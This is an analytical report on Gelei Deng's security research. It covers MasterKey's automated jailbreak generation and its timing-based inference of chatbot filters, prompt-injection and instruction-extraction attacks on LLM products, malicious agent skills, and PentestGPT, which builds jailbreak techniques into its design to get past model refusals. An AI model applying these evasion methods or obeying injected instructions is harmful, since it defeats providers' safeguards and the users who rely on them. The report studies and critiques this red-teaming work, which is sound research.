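# Gelei Deng on automated LLM jailbreaking and AI-driven penetration testing

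## Gelei Deng's research and the security ideas behind it

Gelei Deng is a computer security researcher who earned a doctorate at Nanyang Technological University (NTU) in Singapore. Most of his recent work concerns large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text to generate text. He is best known for two projects with colleagues, MasterKey and PentestGPT. MasterKey, presented at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium in February 2024, trains a language model to write inputs that get past the safeguards of commercial chatbots such as ChatGPT. PentestGPT, presented at the USENIX Security conference in August 2024, uses language models to guide authorised attacks on computer systems so that owners can find weaknesses before criminals do.

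On his home page, Deng describes his interest as using AI and automated systems to "attack AI and cyber systems autonomously" for security testing. This covers two different lines of work. MasterKey targets the LLM itself, testing whether an outsider can make a chatbot break its provider's rules. PentestGPT uses an LLM as a tool to attack ordinary computers through ordinary flaws, such as out-of-date software on a web server.

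### Career and collaborators

Deng did hands-on security work before he turned to language models. A CV from his doctoral years lists a degree in electrical engineering from the Singapore University of Technology and Design, then about a year and a half at the Institute for Infocomm Research, a public research institute, where he did penetration testing and research for Singapore government agencies. He began his doctorate in August 2020, with Tianwei Zhang and Yang Liu as advisers. His entry in dblp, a computer science bibliography, shows that several of his early doctoral papers were about robots, including one on the security of ROS 2, a software framework for building them.

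The work closest to Deng's later research is NAUTILUS, a 2023 project that Deng lists alongside MasterKey in *Publications*. NAUTILUS automatically looks for security flaws in RESTful APIs, the interfaces through which programs send requests to a web service. A weather app, for instance, typically gets its forecast through one. The titles of the NAUTILUS, MasterKey and PentestGPT papers all include the word "automated".

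Deng, Yi Liu, Yuekang Li, Tianwei Zhang and Yang Liu co-wrote all three papers, so calling the research "Deng's work" is shorthand. Yi Liu was a fellow doctoral student at NTU, and Yuekang Li is now a lecturer at the University of New South Wales. Credit for MasterKey in particular is hard to assign to one person, because *MASTERKEY* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) lists Deng and Yi Liu as equal contributors, while NTU's press release credits Yang Liu with leading the study.

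PentestGPT won a Distinguished Artifact Award at USENIX Security 2024. An artifact here is the software or source code behind a paper, which researchers can submit for separate review once the conference has accepted the paper. According to NTU Singapore's *USENIX Security 2024 Distinguished Artifact Award* (2024), the conference accepted 382 papers, reviewers validated the artifacts of 142, and five won the award. PentestGPT scored highest on availability, reproducibility and impact. This is good evidence that outsiders can obtain the software and rerun it, but much weaker evidence of how well it would perform against a real company's network.

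It is not entirely clear where Deng works now. *Research Team*, an undated page on PentestGPT's website, lists him as an AI engineer at Quantstamp, a company that audits blockchain software. But *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, February 2026) gives his affiliation as NTU, and his home page names no employer. Both could be right, since he has combined the two before. His CV lists him at Quantstamp from October 2022, midway through his doctorate.

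The team page also lists him as a member of OpenAI's "Red Team". AI companies have red teams attack their systems to look for dangerous behaviour before a release. His CV describes the role as independent contracting for OpenAI's Red Teaming Network, starting in January 2024. PentestGPT adds that he "contributed to" GPT-4o, a chat model, and Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, but doesn't explain how. Given the contract, he more likely tested them than helped develop them. The page also names him as a winner in the bug bounty programme of Anthropic, another AI company. Such programmes pay outsiders who report flaws.

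### Attacks on language models

Chatbot providers publish policies on what their products may not produce. For the MasterKey project, Deng and colleagues compared the policies of OpenAI, Google's Bard, Microsoft's Bing Chat and the Chinese chatbot Ernie, and found that all four banned illegal uses, harmful or abusive content, adult content, and violations of rights and privacy. A jailbreak is an input that gets a chatbot to produce content its provider forbids. For example, a quiz company's chatbot might be allowed to give hints but not answers. A player who finds a wording that makes it reveal an answer has jailbroken it.

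Either the model or a content moderator can stop that player. The model may refuse because it was trained to. Or it may write the answer, and the content moderator, a separate filter that checks what goes into or comes out of a chatbot, may block it. In the quiz example, the moderator could be a few lines of code that compare each reply with the answer sheet and blank out any match. The two defences can look identical to the player, who gets a short refusal either way. Providers in 2023 disclosed little about which defences they used, and the MasterKey team set out to infer them.

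Prompt injection is a related attack that people often confuse with jailbreaking. The attacker inserts text into an LLM application's input to replace the task its developer or user set. Suppose a shop uses an LLM to summarise its customer reviews each week, and one reviewer adds a line telling it to write a poem about cats. If the LLM writes the poem, the injection has worked, because the application has treated part of a review as an instruction. This is not a jailbreak, since no provider forbids poems about cats. Deng is the second author, after Yi Liu, of a 2023 paper on prompt injection.

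### Attacks with language models

A penetration test is an authorised attack on a computer system to find its weaknesses before criminals do. *PENTESTGPT* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) divides the standard process into five phases: reconnaissance, scanning, vulnerability assessment, exploitation and post-exploitation.

Suppose a public library hires a tester to check its online catalogue. In reconnaissance, the tester learns what systems the library runs. Scanning shows which of those systems answer requests from outside and what software they use. In vulnerability assessment, the tester might find that one server runs an old version with a known flaw. Exploitation means using that flaw to get in, which proves that the danger is real. In post-exploitation, the tester finds out what an intruder could reach from there, such as borrowers' records, and writes the report. A criminal could follow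 the same steps up to the report, but the tester has the library's permission.

Tools can automate individual steps of a penetration test, but deciding where to look next is harder. Deng and colleagues describe testers as combining a broad survey of the target with close study of particular weaknesses, using experience to judge which weaknesses are worth the time. The need for that judgement had kept penetration testing from being fully automated, and the PentestGPT team hoped a language model's general knowledge would help with it.

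Much of the later work uses agents, which are LLMs that run tools, read the results and choose their next action. For example, an agent asked why a website loads slowly can run a speed test, see that one photograph is enormous, shrink it and run the test again, whereas a chatbot can only suggest causes. The original PentestGPT needed a person to carry out the model's suggestions, but newer versions can work without one.

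Researchers often test such systems on capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, security puzzles that a player solves by retrieving a hidden string, the "flag". In an easy one, the flag might be a sentence with every letter moved three places along the alphabet, which the player can read by shifting the letters back. CTFs are convenient because success is unambiguous, but they overstate a player's ability. In their 2026 paper, Deng and colleagues point out that the designers of a CTF make sure it has a solution, whereas a real system may have no exploitable weakness, or may have one somewhere in a very large network. They interpret their own benchmark results as measures of particular technical skills, not as forecasts of performance on real systems.

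### Deng's stated position

Deng has said little about why this research matters. The clearest explanation is in NTU Singapore (2023), the university's 28 December press release on MasterKey. Deng said that as LLMs evolve and gain abilities, manual testing becomes "labour-intensive and potentially inadequate", while automated generation of jailbreak prompts "can ensure comprehensive coverage" of the ways people might misuse a model.

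The argument about labour is stronger than the claim of "comprehensive coverage". Someone who writes test inputs by hand has to repeat much of the work every time a provider updates its model, and a program can do that instead. But when a generator finds no inputs that work, either the chatbot is robust or the generator didn't try the right ones, so a failed search doesn't prove that the chatbot is safe. About one in five queries using MasterKey's own prompts drew a forbidden answer, which is enough to show that a chatbot has a problem but not how many others remain.

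In the same publicity, Deng's co-author Yi Liu described the team as "attacking chatbots by using them against themselves", and another co-author, Yang Liu, said that AI "can be outwitted". Malay Mail (2024) reports that "Mr Liu", evidently Yi Liu, suggested developers could use the technique to test their own models.

The PentestGPT paper takes as its guiding principle the saying that "the best defense is a good offense". Deng and colleagues take their argument for it from earlier work by the researcher Andy Applebaum and others. Traditional defences depend on the defenders' knowledge of their own system, which is always incomplete, while a team that tries to break in encounters the system as it is, including any undocumented parts. The paper also says, much as Deng does in the press release, that penetration testing takes manual effort and specialist knowledge, and that demand exceeds the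 supply of people who have it. The 2026 paper cites an industry estimate that the world lacks 4.7 million cybersecurity professionals, but that figure covers the whole profession, not just penetration testers.

Deng's known public record is technical, with little on wider questions of AI risk and regulation. Dblp lists 77 items under his name up to late February 2026, counting preprints and published versions separately, and none has a title about AI law or regulation. The nearest thing to a general statement on risk is *The Threat of Offensive AI to Organizations*, a 2023 journal article with eleven authors, including Deng and first author Yisroel Mirsky. In May 2023 he gave a 35-minute interview to the SecTools Podcast (2023), which introduced him as a researcher in system security and penetration testing.

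### The dispute over publishing attack research

An obvious objection to this work is that a published attack tool also helps attackers. MasterKey and PentestGPT must work as attacks to be realistic tests, and neither can check whether the person running it has permission. Attackers also have an advantage because they need only one weakness, while defenders have to find and fix them all. NTU Singapore's own press release lends some support to the objection. It says MasterKey can keep creating new jailbreak prompts after developers patch their models, "allowing hackers to beat LLM developers at their own game".

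In MasterKey, Deng and colleagues write that they promptly reported successful jailbreaks to the providers, did no damage to the services, and would not release their complete jailbreak dataset until the problems had been dealt with. They did post the 85 prompts from their first experiment on a project website, but those came from a public website and earlier research, so anyone determined could already have found them. These precautions are real, but they suit a single flaw better than a method. The published description of how to train a prompt generator remains useful to readers even after a company patches the prompts it hears about. The press release also explained one of the team's evasion tricks in plain language.

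PentestGPT is a harder case because the team released the tool itself. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that it could be misused. They promote ethical guidelines and work with security communities to discourage abuse, and they built in monitoring modules to track how people use it.

PentestGPT's monitoring, at least in its current form, can do little to stop a criminal. Help Net Security's *PentestGPT* (2026) reports that the software sends anonymous data by default: the type of target, the length of the session, the tools that ran and whether the agent found a flag. It never sends command outputs or credentials, and a user can turn the reporting off with a single setting. These are sensible choices for a professional tester with a client's secrets to protect, but they also mean that the developers could not identify or stop a misuser. The PentestGPT README states that the data is collected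 to help improve the tool, without mentioning misuse. It limits use to education and authorised testing, but this depends on the user's good faith. The code is under the MIT licence, which lets anyone modify it and pass it on.

OpenAI had trained its models to refuse some requests for hacking material, which also hindered legitimate testing. Deng and colleagues report that they built jailbreak techniques into PentestGPT to get the answers they needed. This makes the objection stronger, because while the techniques remove a nuisance for testers with permission, they also remove one of the few barriers to other users that did not depend on the user's honesty.

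The best argument for publication is that secrecy would have offered less protection than it seems. Jailbreak prompts were circulating online before MasterKey, and PentestGPT directs its users to security tools that were already public. Publication also let other researchers check the claims and build on them, which is what the artifact award recognises. Some of the group's later work moves from attack to defence. Deng was first author of a paper on Oedipus, an LLM-based system for solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out. He then co-wrote a paper proposing a new kind of CAPTCHA based on visual illusions. He has also co-written papers on detecting toxic prompts and strengthening models against jailbreaks.

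None of this shows that defenders gain more from PentestGPT than attackers do. The precautions around the tool are too weak to settle the question, so the case for releasing it depends on who uses it and what they accomplish with it. The project's website lists more than 9,000 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub and more than 1,200 forks (copies that other developers have made), but these figures don't show how many users are hired testers and how many are intruders.

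## MasterKey and related studies of chatbot and agent weaknesses

In the MasterKey study, Deng and colleagues tested the 2023 versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT (with GPT-3.5 and with GPT-4), Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing Chat. The companies have since replaced all of these, so the study's success rates don't describe current chatbots. The study is still worth examining because its headline figure is easy to misread and its method for inferring hidden defences is unusual.

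### How well known jailbreaks worked

Deng and colleagues first tested whether jailbreak prompts already in circulation still worked. They collected 85 prompts and combined each with 20 forbidden questions, five from each of the four categories that every provider banned. The chatbots enforced those four bans, but not all of the providers' other bans. For example, OpenAI's policy prohibited political campaigning, but ChatGPT answered the researchers' test questions about it without any jailbreak.

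The researchers ran each combination ten times on each of the four chatbots, for a total of 68,000 queries, and judged the answers by hand. The prompts succeeded 21.12% of the time on GPT-3.5, 7.13% on GPT-4, 0.40% on Bard and 0.63% on Bing Chat.

Deng and colleagues concluded that Bard and Bing Chat probably had extra defences. The prompts may also have done worse on them because people had written many of the prompts specifically for ChatGPT. Bing Chat is more informative than Bard because Microsoft had built it on GPT-4. The same prompts succeeded about one-eleventh as often on it as on OpenAI's own GPT-4 chatbot, so Microsoft had probably added something that made them less effective.

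Under the stated design, each chatbot should have received 4,250 queries per category, but the published percentages imply 1,700. On GPT-3.5, the paper lists 400 successes with adult content as 23.53%, which is 400 out of 1,700. Deng and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. If the counts are right and all the queries ran, the average success rate on GPT-3.5 was about 8.4%, not 21%. The percentages are probably more reliable, since the paper's later experiment gives almost the same rates for the original prompts. The four chatbots rank in the same order either way.

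### What response times revealed

When ChatGPT refused a request, it named the rule the request violated. Bard and Bing Chat refused without explanation, so the researchers looked for clues in how long the chatbots took to respond. They borrowed the idea from web security, where a tester can learn about a database that returns no useful messages by timing its responses.

An LLM writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so longer answers take longer. Deng and colleagues confirmed this on all four chatbots, where the correlation between length and time ranged from 0.47 on Bing Chat to 0.84 on GPT-4 (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship). The delay before a refusal should therefore show roughly when the chatbot stopped writing. The refusal should come almost at once if a filter checks the user's question, and take as long as a full answer if the filter checks only the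 finished answer. A refusal partway through suggests that something is checking the answer while the model writes it.

To test this on Bard and Bing Chat, the researchers paired a forbidden question with a harmless one and compared the response times with those for two harmless questions. When the forbidden question came second, the total time seemed to change little, which suggested that nothing had screened the input. When it came first, the chatbots stopped early. At 200 tokens, Bard's average time fell from 10.5 seconds to 1.3, and Bing Chat's fell from 20.2 to 4.9. The researchers also varied where a banned word would appear in the answer. The refusal time seemed to follow the word's position, so they inferred that the filter matched keywords.

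The early stop is the strongest of these results. It appeared on both chatbots at all four answer lengths, and the differences are far too large to be chance. Its cause is less certain. A model that declines immediately also finishes early, so timing alone can't show whether a separate filter cut the answer off. In their conference slides, Deng and colleagues say they "assume" a content moderator exists.

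The statistical evidence for the claim that there was no input filter is weaker. Testing two chatbots at four lengths gave eight comparisons, each with a z-score (the size of a difference relative to chance variation) and a p-value (the probability of a difference at least that large if there were no real difference). Deng and colleagues averaged the z-scores to get −1.46 and the p-values to get 0.34, and concluded that the times did not differ. Neither average is a valid summary, because positive and negative z-scores cancel out and the mean of several p-values is not itself a p-value.

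Taken individually, three of the eight comparisons show a significant difference at the usual 0.05 threshold. Bing Chat at 50 tokens, for example, took 13.2 seconds instead of 10.1. These results contradict the claim that the times matched, but they aren't evidence of an input filter, because a filter should have made the chatbots faster and they were slower in all three comparisons. Even eight non-significant results would not have proved the times equal, since noisy data can hide a real difference. To show equality, the researchers would have had to decide in advance the largest difference they would treat as negligible, then show that the data ruled out anything larger.

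The researchers' one better piece of evidence was that both chatbots answered a question that mentioned a forbidden subject but called only for a harmless "yes" or "no". This makes a crude filter on input words unlikely, though a subtler filter could have classified the question as harmless.

The keyword inference has the same statistical problem, but worse. Deng and colleagues report an average z-score of −2.45 and an average p-value of 0.07, and treat the difference as not significant. But a z-score of −2.45 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.014, and seven of the eight individual comparisons are significant. They call their overall picture a "valuable approximation" and mostly hedge their findings with "likely" or "seem to". That is about the right amount of caution for the output checks, but they also state without hedging that neither chatbot filtered its input, and the data don't justify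 that certainty.

### The 21.58% success rate

In the second half of the project, Deng and colleagues fine-tuned Vicuna, an open LLM, to rewrite jailbreak prompts and rewarded it for rewrites that succeeded. The resulting model, MasterKey, produced ten versions of each of the 85 prompts, and the researchers tried all 850 with the 20 questions on each chatbot. For comparison, they had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the original Vicuna rewrite the same prompts without this training. The table shows the percentage of queries that drew a forbidden answer, averaged over the four categories.

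| Prompts | On GPT-3.5 | On GPT-4 | On Bard | On Bing Chat | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 85 | 21.1 | 7.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 7.3 |
| Rewritten by Vicuna | 2.7 | 2.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| Rewritten by GPT-3.5 | 23.6 | 8.3 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 8.7 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4 | 32.7 | 9.8 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 11.5 |
| Rewritten by MasterKey | 43.7 | 14.5 | 14.5 | 13.6 | 21.6 |

MasterKey's reported success rate of 21.58% is the simple average of its four results, and half of it comes from GPT-3.5, the weakest target. Without GPT-3.5, the average is 14.2%. Deng and colleagues compare the 21.58% with 7.33% for the original prompts, a threefold improvement, but the gains differed widely between targets. MasterKey roughly doubled the success rate on the OpenAI models. The more impressive gain was on Bard and Bing Chat, where the rate rose from almost nothing to about one query in seven.

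GPT-4's rewrites are a tougher comparison than the original prompts. Their success rate averaged 11.5% with no special training, so having a capable model rephrase the prompts would have produced about 30% of MasterKey's improvement. The rest presumably came from the training, and performance dropped when the researchers removed either the fine-tuning or the reward. But MasterKey learned from the results of earlier attempts on chatbots, while GPT-4 didn't get that feedback. Deng and colleagues also don't describe setting aside any prompts for testing, so the experiment doesn't show how well MasterKey would work on unfamiliar ones.

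There is some evidence that MasterKey's prompts also work on other chatbots. Chinese translations succeeded 6.45% of the time on Baidu's Ernie, but the trial used only 20 prompts because Baidu suspends accounts after repeated jailbreak attempts.

The researchers also report that 26.05% of the generated prompts worked at least once. If this rate and the average success rate are both averages over the four chatbots, the prompts that worked at least once succeeded on about 83% of queries. The average success rate therefore understates the danger from an attacker who can try many prompts and keep the best.

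The figures overstate the danger in another respect, because Deng and colleagues counted a success whenever the chatbot tried to answer a forbidden question, without checking whether the answer was correct. The success rate therefore measures how often the safeguards failed but doesn't show how often a user got dangerous help.

### Chatbot safeguards since MasterKey

Deng and colleagues recommend that providers train models more thoroughly to resist harmful instructions, check both what users type and what the model writes, analyse context instead of relying on keywords, and automate the search for weaknesses. The team didn't test any of these suggestions. On the project's web page, they say the research has helped strengthen security across the industry, but they don't name any change that a provider made because of it.

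Developers now do much of what the team suggested. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (August 2026) describes five current practices: filtering training data, training models further afterwards, monitoring use, controlling access and evaluating models before release. MasterKey recommended measures similar to all of these except data filtering and access control.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, is the best public evidence on how well deployed safeguards work. It draws on the Institute's tests of leading models since November 2023. According to the government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, every system tested could still be bypassed in some way, but the time testers needed to find a "universal jailbreak" had risen from minutes to several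 hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase.

Progress has been uneven. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the Institute's work, Davies (2025) reported that jailbreaking took 5 hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content, the category closer to what MasterKey tested. More capable models were not reliably harder to jailbreak, as capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance. Davies attributes the gains to engineering effort.

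In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

Safeguards also differ a lot between companies. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, which estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help from a model with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. In the same tests, the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed for less than $300 per model, while those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, though other methods might still break them.

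None of these figures is comparable to MasterKey's 21.58%. Davies describes a universal jailbreak as one that a person can reuse to get accurate, harmful information over many exchanges, whereas MasterKey counted single attempted answers. A model could take hours to jailbreak in Davies's sense and still occasionally give a forbidden reply.

### Prompt injection in applications

A company that builds a product on an LLM also risks having users replace the task it set for the model. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt Injection attack against LLM-integrated Applications*, tested this on 36 real products, including writing assistants and business tools. In a pilot on ten of them, existing injection techniques had partial success on only two. Some products treated user input as material to analyse rather than a request to follow. Others required a strict format, or processed the text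 in several steps that disrupted the attack.

The team then built its own automated attack and gave it five goals, such as revealing the product's hidden instructions or writing unrelated code. The team ran the attack five times for each goal on each product. It worked at least once on 31 of the 36 products (86.1%), and every time on most of those. Ten vendors confirmed the problem, including Notion, whose note-taking software had more than 20 million users.

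The consequences were mainly commercial. The researchers extracted the hidden instructions of Writesonic, a writing assistant, and used them to build a close imitation of the service. Writesonic's developers confirmed the leak. The researchers could also use the LLM behind another company's service, Parea, for their own purposes at that company's expense.

The 86.1% figure may not represent the wider market, because the researchers picked products from an online directory, partly for ease of access. The figure also counts failures of different severity. Getting a general-purpose chatbot to write some code is much less serious than getting it to reveal its instructions, which happened with 13 products. The study covers only text that the user types. Liu and colleagues explicitly excluded attacks in which an outsider plants instructions in material the application reads, as the reviewer did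 in the earlier example of a shop's review summariser. These attacks matter more for agents, which read a lot of outside material and can act on it.

### Unsafe agent skills

Agents also take instructions from add-ons. A "skill" is a package of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that teaches an agent a task such as reviewing code. Online marketplaces accept skills from the public without requiring a security review, and an agent may run a skill's scripts with all the user's permissions.

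For *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues collected 42,447 agent skills from two marketplaces in December 2025. Deng is the sixth of eight authors. After removing duplicates and unusable entries, the team scanned 31,132 skills with pattern-matching rules and LLM classifiers, and flagged 26.1% as containing at least one vulnerability. Allowing for scanner errors, they estimated the true figure at 23–30%.

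"Vulnerability" is a broad term here. Almost half of the flagged skills (12.8% of all skills) had only low-severity problems, such as relying on outside software without specifying a version, which is careless but not an attack. Another 8.1% of all skills were ambiguous, and 5.2% had high-severity patterns that, according to the paper's abstract, strongly suggest malicious intent. On 200 skills that experts had labelled by hand, 86.7% of the scanner's flags were correct, and it found 82.5% of the vulnerable skills. Some flags are inevitable because a skill for security testing has to do things that look dangerous. The researchers advise treating the 26.1% as "patterns warranting review", not as confirmed malicious skills.

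*Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with some of the same authors, including Deng, shows how much that distinction matters. The team gathered 98,380 skills from the same marketplaces in January 2026, and static checks flagged 4,287 as suspicious. The team ran these in isolated environments containing fake passwords to see whether any would try to steal the passwords, then reviewed by hand the 762 that did something worrying.

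The team confirmed 157 skills as malicious, or 0.16% of the total. A single actor was responsible for just over half, and the marketplaces removed all 157 after the team reported them. The count is a minimum, because the team didn't run the skills that passed the static checks, and a skill that delays its malicious behavior could pass a 60-second test. Still, the rate is about one-thirtieth of the 5.2% that the earlier study reported as showing signs of malice. Even allowing for the different samples and a cautious definition, the earlier study's high-severity patterns look like a poor guide to intent.

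### Whether users notice a compromised agent

If an attack on an agent succeeds, the person using it may be the last safeguard. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026; Deng is fifth of seven authors) recruited 303 people online to work with agents that the researchers had secretly compromised. Each person did three of nine scenarios, which included choosing a job candidate, preparing a medical report and planning a trip. In the hiring scenario, for example, a hidden note in a CV skewed the agent's ranking. Afterwards the researchers asked whether anything had seemed unusual, and counted "unsure" as well as "yes".

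Participants saw one of three kinds of warning. Of those who saw a single notice at the start, 8.6% noticed a problem. The rate was 20.0% with a reminder beside every response and 25.0% with an alert that interrupted the task when the agent produced suspicious output. Far fewer people correctly identified the attack, including only 2.7% of those who saw the single notice.

The paper's abstract gives 8.6% as the share of all participants who noticed an attack, but that was the rate in the group with the weakest warning. The rate across all groups was 14.1%. Both figures may count individual tasks rather than people, because Li and colleagues also list 85 of the 303 participants, or 28%, as having perceived an attack. The group sizes are also inconsistent. They are 101, 103 and 99 in the description of the method, but 183, 60 and 60 in the results.

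The study's claim that experts are more susceptible than other users is weak. Among people who saw the single notice, technical professionals noticed 6.8% of the time and everyone else 9.6%, a gap that could easily be chance in groups of 69 and 114. Every task contained an attack, so the study also couldn't measure false alarms, or how often people would have found something "unusual" about an agent that was working properly.

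The results for the interrupting alert are more useful to designers. It helped most where people could easily check the agent's work. In a web search task, the rate at which people noticed attacks rose from 9.8% with the single notice to 50% with the alert, but in the travel task it rose only from 7.9% to 15%. The researchers had planted the attacks and knew where they were, whereas a real product would first have to detect the suspicious output. Even with an alert on the screen, people still missed three-quarters of the attacks.

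## How PentestGPT guides a penetration test

Before building PentestGPT, Deng and colleagues measured how far language models could get in a penetration test. Existing benchmarks mostly recorded whether the final break-in succeeded, which gives no credit for partial progress. The team built a new benchmark from 13 machines on HackTheBox and VulnHub, two platforms that offer deliberately vulnerable computers for training. Seven were easy, four medium and two hard.

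The researchers divided the standard solution for each machine into sub-tasks, 182 in total. A sub-task is one step of the test, such as finding open ports (numbered channels for network connections) or exploiting a particular flaw. Three certified penetration testers then attacked the machines independently, and the team revised the sub-tasks for machines that turned out to have more than one valid solution.

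### What the models could do unaided

The chatbots in the study could only produce text, so a certified tester carried out each instruction and reported the result. The researchers told the testers to follow the instructions exactly, even when they saw an obvious mistake. Testers still used their own expertise to operate graphical tools and to adjust instructions that would have worked only on an older version of a tool.

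GPT-4 completed 95 of the 182 sub-tasks, Bard 50 and GPT-3.5 42. GPT-4 also completed five whole machines, Bard two and GPT-3.5 one, but none of them completed a hard machine. According to the August 2023 preprint, each model had five tries at each machine, and a sub-task counted if any try succeeded. The scores are therefore higher than a user could expect from a single run.

The models were good at using standard tools and reading the results. For example, each completed 9 of the 12 port-scanning sub-tasks. Deng and colleagues also list code analysis among the models' strengths, but even GPT-4 completed only 5 of the 18 code-analysis sub-tasks.

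The most common cause of failure was lost context, which the researchers recorded 74 times in 195 runs. A model can take into account only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a long test can exceed that limit. A password found early in the test may then be outside the window when the tester reaches the login page that needs it.

The models also focused too heavily on the latest lead. They would pursue one service until they had exhausted it, while an experienced tester would stop to compare it with the alternatives. A larger context window would not necessarily fix this, because models tend to give too much weight to recent text even when the whole conversation fits.

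Invented or incorrect commands were another frequent problem, with 55 cases. The models often picked the right tool but the wrong settings, and occasionally the tool did not exist. They also unnecessarily suggested guessing passwords by brute force 235 times, more than the next three kinds of wasted effort combined.

### Three modules and a task tree

PentestGPT divides the work among three modules, each with its own LLM conversation. Deng and colleagues modelled this on human teams, in which a lead tester plans the attack and others carry out individual tasks without needing to know everything about it.

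The reasoning module has the role of lead tester. To address both lost context and fixation, the team designed it to keep a Pentesting Task Tree, a written record of what has been tried, what was found and what remains to do. Formally, every node in the tree except the root has exactly one parent, and each node has attributes such as its status. In practice, the tree is a nested list. For example, "Test the website" might be an item under "Test the open services", with "look for hidden pages" below it, marked as still to do.

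After each result, the module updates the tree and checks that only the tree's end points have changed. One result should affect only the task it came from, so a change higher up suggests that the model has garbled the record, and the module sends it back for correction. This check can protect the tree's structure, but it doesn't test whether a finding is true, so an invented result entered at an end point would pass. The module then lists the open tasks and recommends the most promising one. Considering all the open tasks together is meant to stop the model from simply continuing with the latest task.

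It is also doubtful whether the released software performs the check at all. In *Guided Reasoning in LLM-Driven Penetration Testing Using Structured Attack Trees*, Nakano, Fayyazi and colleagues (2025) report that PentestGPT has no function that implements it. In *Towards Automated Penetration Testing*, Isozaki, Shrestha and colleagues (2024) report that the software stores the tree only as ordinary text, not as a data structure that a program could easily inspect. They also found that each module uses only the last five exchanges, and suspect that this is why PentestGPT still lost information. In one of their tests, by the time the model had obtained the credentials for a remote-login service, it was no longer taking that service into account.

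The generation module is designed to reduce faulty commands. It receives a single task in a fresh conversation, so the rest of the test can't interfere. It expands the task into detailed steps that suit the available tools, then turns each step into an exact command or a description of what to click.

The parsing module condenses material before it reaches the other two modules. The output of one scanning tool can run to thousands of tokens, most of them irrelevant. The module handles tool output, web pages, source code and the user's comments, but the user has to specify the type of each input. Users can question the reasoning module in a separate conversation without changing the original record, or tell it to revise the tree.

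PentestGPT also relies on the jailbreak techniques mentioned earlier to get past the models' refusals.

### One cycle on the Carrier machine

Deng and colleagues illustrate the process with Carrier, a medium-difficulty HackTheBox machine. The example starts after a scan has found three ports, used for file transfer, remote login and a website. The only task in the tree that is ready to begin is identifying the software behind each port. The reasoning module passes this task to the generation module, which writes the command. The user runs it and pastes back the result.

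The new scan identifies the remote-login and web software, but reports the file-transfer port as "filtered", meaning something such as a firewall is blocking access. The reasoning module adds these findings to the tree and compares the new version with the old one. The user now has two open tasks, examining the website and checking the remote-login software for known flaws. The module recommends the website, on the grounds that web services are usually more vulnerable. The generation module then writes instructions for a standard web scanner, and the cycle repeats.

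### Results on the benchmark

The table shows how many sub-tasks and whole machines each system completed. The last three rows come from an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system to measure what that part contributes.

| System | Easy (77) | Medium (71) | Hard (34) | All sub-tasks (182) | Whole machines (13) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 alone | 24 | 13 | 5 | 42 | 1 |
| Bard alone | 29 | 16 | 5 | 50 | 2 |
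| GPT-4 alone | 55 | 30 | 10 | 95 | 5 |
| PentestGPT with GPT-3.5 | 31 | 14 | 5 | 50 | 2 |
| PentestGPT with GPT-4 | 69 | 57 | 12 | 138 | 8 |
| With GPT-4, no parsing | 62 | 44 | 9 | 115 | 6 |
| With GPT-4, no generation | 56 | 35 | 9 | 100 | 5 |
| With GPT-4, no reasoning | 44 | 23 | 7 | 74 | 4 |

The paper's abstract reports a 228.6% increase in completed tasks over GPT-3.5. This figure compares PentestGPT running on GPT-4, which completed 138 sub-tasks, with GPT-3.5 on its own, which completed 42. About half of the gain comes from switching to a better model. When PentestGPT ran on GPT-3.5, it completed 50 sub-tasks, only 19% more than GPT-3.5 alone.

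The comparison with GPT-4 is fairer, but the published figure of 58.6% is probably too high. It requires a baseline of 87 sub-tasks, while the published table gives 95. The preprint's table gave 87, and a bar chart in the published paper still does. The team evidently revised the table without updating the chart or the percentage. With a baseline of 95, the improvement is 45%, which is still substantial.

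Most of the improvement was on medium machines, where the total rose from 30 sub-tasks to 57. On hard machines it rose only from 10 to 12, and PentestGPT completed neither of them. Deng and colleagues reasonably attribute the small gain on hard machines to their design, which helps a model organise what it knows but doesn't teach it about new vulnerabilities.

PentestGPT's better organisation helped it break into Hackable II, a VulnHub machine whose solution depends on recognising that two services share the same files. GPT-4 alone found a weakness in one service but never connected it to the other, while PentestGPT examined both and found the overlap. PentestGPT still had some of GPT-4's flaws, such as always trying to guess the remote-login password. It also couldn't interpret images and struggled to write working attack code.

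In the ablation, PentestGPT without its reasoning module completed 53.6% as many sub-tasks as the full version. This figure probably exaggerates the module's contribution. The version without it did worse than GPT-4 with no modules at all, apparently because the generation module's long outputs cluttered the conversation. The drop therefore reflects both the loss of the task tree and the harm the generation module does without the reasoning module.

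Without its generation module, PentestGPT still had the task tree but completed only 100 sub-tasks, barely more than GPT-4 alone. The tree seems to have been of little use without a separate module to carry out its plans. Removing the parsing module reduced performance the least. Deng and colleagues call the drop slight, since GPT-4's context window could usually hold the raw output, but PentestGPT completed 23 fewer sub-tasks and two fewer machines.

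### Tests by other researchers

Nakano and colleagues ran PentestGPT on ten HackTheBox machines with 103 sub-tasks. With GPT-4 it completed 75.7% of them, almost the same as the 75.8% in the original study. This supports the main result well, although the machines were different.

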